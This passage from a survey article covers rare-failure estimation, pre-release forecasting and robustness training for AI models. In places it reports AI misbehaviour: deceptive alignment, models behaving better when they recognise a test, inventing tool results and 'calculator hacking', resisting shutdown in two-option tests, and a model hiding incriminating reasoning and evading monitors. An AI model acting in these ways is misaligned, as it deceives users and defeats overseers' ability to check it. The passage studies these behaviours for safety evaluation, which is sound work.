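| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 30.5% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The figures describe how models react to artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues state that they are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". Phi-4-reasoning, for example, doesn't write 20,000 tokens in reply to every ordinary question. The figures can still be useful for comparing models on the same prompts, or for checking whether an update has made a model less likely to get stuck.

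With the same surrogate, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, about 39 times as often as Claude. This comparison may overstate the difference, because a safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude. If none of the blocked prompts could produce a long answer, Claude's rate on the others was about 0.12%, and GPT-5.4's rate was about 11 times Claude's. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

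Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against plain sampling in four cases, with five runs in each, and the average estimates fell within the plain samples' 95% intervals. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those tests. Ties, such as many answers of exactly the same length, can bias an estimate because the threshold may not separate exactly a tenth of the answers. Many of the behaviours weren't rare under the artificial prompts. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, at least a tenth of the first 200 answers were failures, so RareTrap used plain sampling.

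### Estimates from inside the model

Research on this problem in language models began with a narrower question. In 2024, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, asked how often a model's most probable next token would be one particular token t, when the inputs x come from a precisely defined distribution D. If M(x) is the token the model chooses, the probability to estimate is

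P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D.

A single token is very different from a harmful answer, but it is easy to recognise, and the models were small enough for the researchers to find the true probabilities by brute force. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes such estimates as a possible way to limit the worst behaviour of AI systems. One concern it raises is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while having different aims. Such a model might misbehave only on inputs that no tester has thought to try.

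Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling over inputs with methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activations. One extrapolation method, quadratic logit decomposition, takes the activations from n ordinary inputs and splits each into a part that lies in the direction favouring the target token and a part that contains everything else. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial activations, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million. Some of these may produce the target token even if none of the original inputs did.

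The weakness of this method is that it assumes the two parts vary independently. If a strong push towards the target token always comes with an equally strong push towards another token, the real model will never output the target, but some of the artificial combinations will produce it. The estimate can therefore be too high.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested these methods on 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, using models with one, two and four layers. Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens because its search found no input that produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method applies the staged approach of subset simulation to activations, using the target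 token's lead over competing tokens as the score. It was less biased than quadratic logit decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token.

The best method depended on how much an underestimate matters. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p with

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

Lower scores are better on this measure. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. Quadratic logit decomposition scored better than the staged method because its errors were mostly overestimates. When the scoring treated errors in both directions about equally, the staged method did better on two of the three models and tied on the other.

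Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may reasonably prefer estimates that err on the high side. But estimates that are consistently too high could lead a developer to spend months on a very rare problem while neglecting a more common one.

Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's results but looks worse in the later ones. One likely reason is that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula, which removed the zeros. Parulekar and Liu left out this adjustment, which used the true probabilities that nobody would have in practice.

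Even the "true" values are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because they are estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in that sample, so its estimated probability has a relative error of nearly 50%.

### From a failure rate to reliability

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before language models existed, for instance when estimating the probability that a nuclear power station's protection system would fail when called on. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to language models. It defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, under a stated operational profile (the distribution of inputs that a system receives in actual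 use).

The profile matters because the same model can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. If a share wᵢ of queries belongs to type i, and the model fails on that type with probability pᵢ, the overall failure rate is Σ wᵢpᵢ. Suppose a model fails on one factual question in 100,000 and one programming task in 1,000. For customers whose queries are 95% factual questions and 5% programming tasks, the failure rate is about 6 in 100,000. For a software company whose queries are 10% factual questions and 90% programming tasks, it is about 90 in 100,000, or 15 times as high.

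None of the estimates above uses a realistic profile. Angell and colleagues used a list of harmful requests, Kim and colleagues gave every combination of names and numbers the same probability, and Eshra and colleagues built prompts from random numbers. To predict failures in use, a developer would have to combine estimates like these with data on how often people send each kind of query. The same is true of the forecasts for larger numbers of queries, discussed in the next section.

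A single estimate of the failure rate isn't enough to predict how reliably a system will perform over a long period, because reliability also depends on how uncertain that estimate is. If a model is known to fail on average once in 10,000 tasks, the chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a failure is 37%. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10,000, the average rate is the same, but the chance of completing them all without a failure is 57%.

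When a test contains no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on what the tester believed beforehand. Bayesian statistics represents those beliefs as a prior distribution and updates it with the test results. After 1,000 clean tests, a tester who started out considering all failure rates equally likely would estimate an average rate of about 0.1%. One who had good earlier evidence of a rate around 0.01% would now estimate about 0.009%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate results for a set of reasonable priors and report the range. This is more honest than choosing one prior, but the range can be very wide when failures are rare.

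The model also uses results from one task to estimate the probability of failure on related tasks. For example, results for programming in Python affect the estimate for C++, but results for legal questions don't. The model assumes that each task starts in a fresh session and succeeds or fails independently, so it doesn't apply to long conversations or to agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

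### How the methods compare

| Study | What varies | Access needed | What identifies a failure | Failures it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Sampled answers to a fixed query | Model weights | A language model acting as judge | Kinds that the shifted model rarely produces |
| Kim and colleagues | Names and numbers in a template | Ordinary queries | The known correct answer | Scattered failures, and anything outside the templates |
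| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | Ordinary queries and a surrogate | Length or a repetition score | Failures with no intermediate degrees |
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Inputs from a defined distribution | Model weights and exact input probabilities | One chosen token | Inputs that the search doesn't find |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same inputs, through their activations | Model weights | One chosen token | Activations that the fitted distribution makes too unlikely |

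An outside researcher can use only subset simulation and the cross-entropy method, which need just ordinary queries, and neither works for every failure. Subset simulation needs intermediate thresholds, and there may be none for a leaked password or a sudden insult, because the answers to similar prompts may give no warning. The cross-entropy method doesn't need warning signs, but it needs a family of questions with known answers. For open-ended harm, importance sampling with a shifted model is the most practical of these methods, but it requires access to the model's weights.

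When the harm is open-ended, the estimate also depends on the judge. Suppose the true probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁵, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. On average, the estimate will be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times too high, and nearly all of it will come from false alarms. The harmful answers the judge misses make little difference. Better sampling can't correct this, because it estimates how often the judge flags answers, rightly or wrongly. Angell and colleagues also warn that a capable model with bad aims might produce harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise, which would make the estimate too low.

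Researchers can check these methods only where brute force is feasible. Wu and Hilton's benchmark includes probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, but only for single tokens in tiny models. The tests on complete answers go down to roughly 10⁻⁴. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁸ for a harmful answer from a large model therefore means assuming that the method works as well there as it does for failures thousands of times more common. Agreement between two methods with different weaknesses would provide some reassurance, but both could still miss the same kind of failure.

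This probability is even harder to estimate for agents. Angell and colleagues give a formula that extends importance sampling to conversations with a simulated user, where the weight is a product over all the model's replies, but they didn't test the formula. The weights of single answers already vary a lot, and when weights are multiplied over hundreds of steps, a few runs could determine the whole estimate.

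## Forecasting failures before a model is released

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge how it will behave on queries that nobody has sent yet. It can measure how close the queries in a small test set come to causing a failure and extrapolate to a much larger set. A developer that already runs a chatbot can also take real conversations with its current model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures.

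### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

A test can be informative even when every answer in it is acceptable. If one query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and another of 10⁻⁹, a single answer to each will almost certainly look fine, but the query at 10⁻⁴ is far closer to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues measure these probabilities and track how the highest ones grow with the number of queries:

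1. Draw m test queries from the distribution that the model will meet in use, and estimate each query's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Rank the scores. Assume that a share 1/(m + 1) of all queries would reach the highest score, 2/(m + 1) the second highest, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
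5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. Read off the score Q at that point and convert it back to a probability, exp(−exp(−Q)).

The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability between 0 and 1, because any value of ψ converts back to a probability in that range. A straight line through raw probabilities would soon rise above 1.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the share of draws above a high score x is roughly e^(−(x − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of this share is −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line in x. The theory doesn't guarantee that a model's scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues motivate that choice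 by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, and then test whether it works.

At the score Q that one query in n exceeds, S is 1/n, so the line gives

log(1/n) = aQ + b,

and since log(1/n) = −log n,

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints log n − b instead of log n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct sign.

Suppose the top 1% of queries starts at an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If ψ follows a straight line, −log p falls by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries, to 6.1 for the top 0.01% and 4.1 for the top 0.001%. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is therefore e^(−4.1), or about 1.7%. The printed formula would give 99.6%. Errors that large would have ruined the paper's tests, so the mistake is probably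 only in the text.

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the illustration, it is 1.7% for 100,000 queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the same line gives about one query in 2.4 billion.
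- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once. For the same 100,000 queries it is about 12%, because many small probabilities add up.

A developer worried that one user could find a reliable way to cause harm would look at the worst query. Aggregate risk matters more when a single bad answer to any user would be a disaster.

### How accurate the forecasts were

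In the main tests, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for hazardous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues forecast worst-query risk from test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared the forecasts with the actual worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. Their log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The paper gives average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into factors.

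| Measure | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 times | 235 times |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 19 times | 330 times |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, the share was 86%. If the 72% figure and the typical error of a factor of 47 come from the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

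The method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same harmful information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a particular keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of about a factor of 3. When no test query produced harmful answers at least 50% of the time but a later one did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

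Jones and colleagues also studied failures that occur without an attacker. They wrote roughly 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions, such as whether to accept or resist a temporary shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by a factor of only about 1.15, though the baseline was nearly as accurate, at 1.3. A model's answers to two-option questions may also be a poor predictor of what it does in an open-ended task.

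All the models in these tests date from 2024. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a day's traffic on a service with billions of messages means extrapolating more than a millionfold. Jones and colleagues point out that this is only a little further along a logarithmic axis. But each extra factor of ten also adds kinds of query that were too rare to appear in smaller samples, and the fitted line contains no information about those.

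### Where the extrapolation breaks down

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They took prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst case among 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, even though the second set was only about eight times as large as the first.

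They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight up to the number of queries in deployment, which is false for many common distributions. If the tail is heavier than the line assumes, the worst scores rise faster than forecast. The second is that the test set contains the kinds of query that will turn out worst. A kind of query that makes up one in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but will appear about ten times in 100,000 queries. If that kind is much riskier than the rest, the forecast will be far too low, and drawing the line better can't fix this.

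Their analysis also suggests why Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be too high. The highest score in a random sample is, on average, rarer than its rank implies. This makes the fitted line too steep, so extending it overstates the risk. The bias provides a useful margin of safety, but it doesn't protect against failures on a kind of query missing from the sample.

Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make the forecast accurate. In an artificial game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. For a small model on the toxic prompts, the median reduction was a modest factor of 3.3. The method also requires repeating the training for each kind of failure to be forecast.

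The forecasts also need an elicitation probability for every test query. Angell and colleagues showed that their importance-sampling estimates, which take less compute, can be used in an extreme-value forecast, although their deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as their test set.

### Replaying real conversations

The hazardous requests in Jones and colleagues' tests came from a language model. OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from real use instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it as follows:

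1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a language model with fixed instructions grade the replies for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
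5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The last step makes the forecast checkable, unlike most safety tests. Williams and colleagues checked forecasts for three releases, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the rates may not hold for those groups.

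Replayed conversations also usually look more like real use to a model than written tests do. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

### How accurate the simulation was

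Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows the rates per 100,000 replies for five of them, chosen to include both good and bad forecasts.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
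| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. The largest errors were roughly ten times that. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast.

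Developers may care most about whether a problem will get better or worse. For disallowed content, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

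That gap is smaller if three cases about extremist content are excluded. The difficult prompts had produced no failures from either model in those cases, so they wrongly predicted no change, which accounts for three of their six misses. In the remaining 10 cases, the simulation was right 9 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. When small changes are also counted, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

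Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a simple baseline, the forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They had preregistered the prediction that the simulation would be more accurate, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Selecting them afterwards also excludes the cases where a forecast of no change does best.

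The researchers had improved the simulation since making their original forecasts, so they finalized the forecasts in this comparison after GPT-5.4's release, but before they looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts, made before the release, did not clearly beat the simple forecast either.

To find the source of the errors, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations that the same model had already had with users. Neither the model nor the users' messages had changed, so any difference from the real failure rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect one, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is good news for OpenAI, which can fix its own test software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

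### What the simulation can find

The audit step is meant to catch problems that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their audit found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. But they ran the audit after the fact, and calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result is little evidence that an audit would catch rarer problems. The simulation may also misjudge the rate of a behaviour that the audit finds, as calculator hacking produced the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4.

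OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations for most of the releases, so they could expect to see a behaviour that rare only once. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, a failure at that rate would happen about 13,000 times a day.

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations, which people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to spot large problems but not to decide close comparisons. It might also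 work less well for other companies' models, because its conversations come from ChatGPT.

### Simulated customers at a bank

A company without many suitable conversations can use a language model to simulate users. The digital bank Nubank does this for the agents that handle customers' questions about their cards. The simulated customers reply to the agent throughout a conversation, and the software returns invented results whenever the agent looks up an account or orders a new card.

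Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested the simulation in *Screen Before You Serve* on four versions of an agent that had already served real customers. They scored 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations per version on five pass-or-fail checks. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. This is weak evidence, since a random ranking of four versions would do at least as well one time in six. A simpler simulator, built by prompting a language model directly, did worse and ranked the best version last.

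The simulated customers wrote much more than real ones. In 89.0% of real conversations, the customer used 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. An agent that misreads short, hurried messages could therefore look better in simulation than it is.

Nubank uses the simulation to decide which changes to test with real customers, which is less demanding than forecasting exact rates. In one round, Alcobaça and colleagues tried 29 combinations of model and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The open model they chose looked promising overall but failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use. They improved its instructions before testing it with customers. In the live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not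 change significantly.

This shows that the screening can lead to a good choice, but not that it was better than other ways of choosing. The result also concerns failures that occur in a few per cent of conversations or more. If a failure didn't appear in 250 conversations, its rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three.

### How the approaches fit together

Replaying conversations gives realistic queries but can't measure failures too rare to appear in the sample. Extrapolation can estimate rarer failures, but its accuracy depends on the quality of its test queries. A developer could combine the two methods by estimating elicitation probabilities for a sample of real conversations and fitting the line to the highest ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage, and Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting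 for this afterwards. Neither group tested a combination.

The combination would take a lot of compute, because deployment simulation needs one reply per conversation, while measuring an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ by plain sampling takes tens of thousands. It would also work only for failures whose probability varies by degrees from query to query. If a model always fails on one rare kind of query and never on anything similar, the failure can't be predicted from the other queries.

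Simulated users are most useful when a product is new and there are no conversations to replay. A staged release, which gives the model to a small group of users first, would then provide real conversations to replace the simulated ones.

### Changing users, live tools and blind judges

All these forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the ones in the sample. In OpenAI's tests, changes in what people asked caused smaller errors than the simulated environment did, but each model was only modestly better than the last. A model with a new ability attracts new kinds of requests, which are rare in old conversations. Rates also varied from week to week for the same model, often by more than they changed between models. Williams and colleagues suspect that using only the most recent conversations would help.

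People also adapt to a particular model. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't change their approach in response to the model's answers. OpenAI's simulation regenerates a single reply, so it can't show what a user would have tried next. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but those estimates were averages over ordinary traffic, where few people try to break the model.

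Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, with access to a copy of the code and records of the tools' earlier responses. A model asked to tell a real run from a simulated one chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the code and records, the model chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. A convincing imitation can still be wrong about what a command would have done. Nubank's simulation leaves out the bank's own systems, so it can't reveal whether an agent would order the same card twice because a database responded slowly.

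The most troublesome errors may come from the graders, because OpenAI uses the same ones before and after release. If they miss a kind of harm, it will be absent from both the forecast and the later check, and the forecast will look accurate. For several kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user, the graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative as models change.

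OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to. Other tests also found Astra better behaved, so the drop in flags probably reflects at least some real improvement. But a model that misbehaved just as often and revealed less of it would also receive fewer flags, so the count alone doesn't show whether Astra misbehaved less or only revealed less.

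## Training models to be less fragile

A developer who can forecast a model's failures still has to prevent them. The most direct way is to find inputs the model gets wrong and train it on them. This works well against the failures the developer has found, but much less well against others.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make:

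min_θ E[ max_η J(θ, x + η, y) ].

Here J is the loss, x is an image with the correct label y, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum covers every perturbation η within the limit ε. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training images and give each one a small random perturbation.
2. Run several steps of projected gradient descent on each image.
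3. Keep the altered images fixed and adjust the weights once to lower the loss, using the original labels.
4. Move to the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the weights have changed.

In a linear model with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact formula, which shows what this training does. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the score is w·x + b, the worst perturbation lowers the score for the correct label by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Adversarial training therefore minimises

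log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε Σ|wᵢ|)).

In the earlier example of a colour image with 150,528 input values, ε Σ|wᵢ| was about 6, enough to turn a 95% prediction into a 4% one and raise the loss from 0.05 to about 3.1. The network can avoid this increase by giving less weight to pixels that carry little information. Suppose ε is 0.03 and a pixel averages 0.50 in pictures of cats and 0.52 in pictures of dogs. An attacker can shift the pixel by more than that difference, so relying on it does more harm than good. An ordinary model would become more accurate by adding up thousands of such small differences, many of which a robust model has to give up. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks use faint patterns that do predict the label.

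The method also takes a lot of computing power, because each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes nine times as much computation.

Training against attacks that take less computation can teach a network to rely on the wrong cues. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained ImageNet classifiers mainly to resist single-step attacks, and succeeded. But some of the networks became more accurate on altered images than on the originals. The attack had used the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contained information about the label, and the networks had learned to use it.

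### How robust the best image classifiers are

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each benchmark and limit. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Benchmark and limit | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model |
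|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The leaderboard is incomplete, and its newest model dates from 2024. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under the same limit, using a model with a billion parameters and more than a billion training images. To reduce computation, they trained mostly on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a smaller test, shrinking the images cut computation by about 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points.

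The last column of the table overstates how much accuracy robust models lose, because the best ordinary models often have different designs. Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, since all 30 comparisons used the same design, while about half of the comparisons overall used only a similar one. It may still be slightly too low, because many of the ordinary models' scores come from older training recipes.

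A loss of 8.5 points is hard to justify in most products. Raff and colleagues calculate that, if all errors are equally harmful, it is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than about a tenth of all inputs. Even that threshold assumes the robust model resists every attack, but the best models in the table still fail on a large share of them.

### Whether scale can close the gap to people

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much larger models and datasets would help. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

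A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data.

They used the fitted curve to choose better settings, and one of their networks reached 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. But the curve levels off at about 90%. Getting close to that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time. That estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments, which together used a little over 10²² operations. The curve is reasonable evidence that scaling up the 2024 methods won't be enough, but a better training method would have a different curve.

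People may not do much better than 90% on this test either. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%. The attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted, for example by making a horse look like another animal or like nothing in particular. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 images invalid for this reason. Excluding those images, the network scored 79.5% and people about 96.5%.

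A fault in the benchmark therefore explains part of the apparent gap on CIFAR-10, but 17 points remain. The human figure is not strictly a robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network. An attack designed for human vision might have fooled people more often.

A network can resist small perturbations and still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers labeled differently. One classifier might confidently label a picture a lion while the other labeled it a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

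The four classifiers used to make the pictures predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, largely because of how the test was designed. The two classifiers used for each picture always disagreed about it, so exactly one matched each person's choice and their average had to be 50%. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Training a network to ignore faint noise evidently doesn't teach it to put the boundary between lions and dogs where people do.

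### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

A model's measured robust accuracy can fall when someone develops a better attack, but randomized smoothing guarantees that no attack within a certain distance of an input can change the model's prediction. *Auto-ART*, a 2026 review, credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing the method.

Instead of classifying an image once, the software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer then can't change under any perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

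R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in the earlier formula linking errors in noise to the distance of the nearest error.

The guarantee holds because shifting an image by a distance r changes these probabilities only gradually. In the worst case, a flat boundary, the winner's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). R is the distance at which the two are equal. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, and R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

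The software has to estimate the probabilities from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives a 95% lower bound on p_A of about 0.997, so the certified radius with σ = 0.5 is 1.37. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to about 2.0. More noise increases the radius for given probabilities, but it also hides the object, so the classifier makes more mistakes and p_A drops.

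A radius of 1.16 is small for a large photograph. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by 0.003, less than the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. The ImageNet limit of 4/255 in the table above allows perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 6.1, about five times the certified radius.

The certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. A classifier that confidently mistakes a panda for a gibbon can have a certificate for "gibbon". The certificate doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a lot, or an unusual scene, which is a different image rather than a slightly altered one. It doesn't cover typos either, because the difference between "48" and "84" can't be measured in pixel changes. Someone could define a certificate for text, but it would cover only the edits in its definition.

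### Training language models on altered text

The simplest counterpart for text is to add typos and rewordings to the training data while keeping the correct answers the same. A model can then learn that "expkains" usually means "explains". The developer has to choose which edits to include and leave out any that change the meaning, such as swapped digits.

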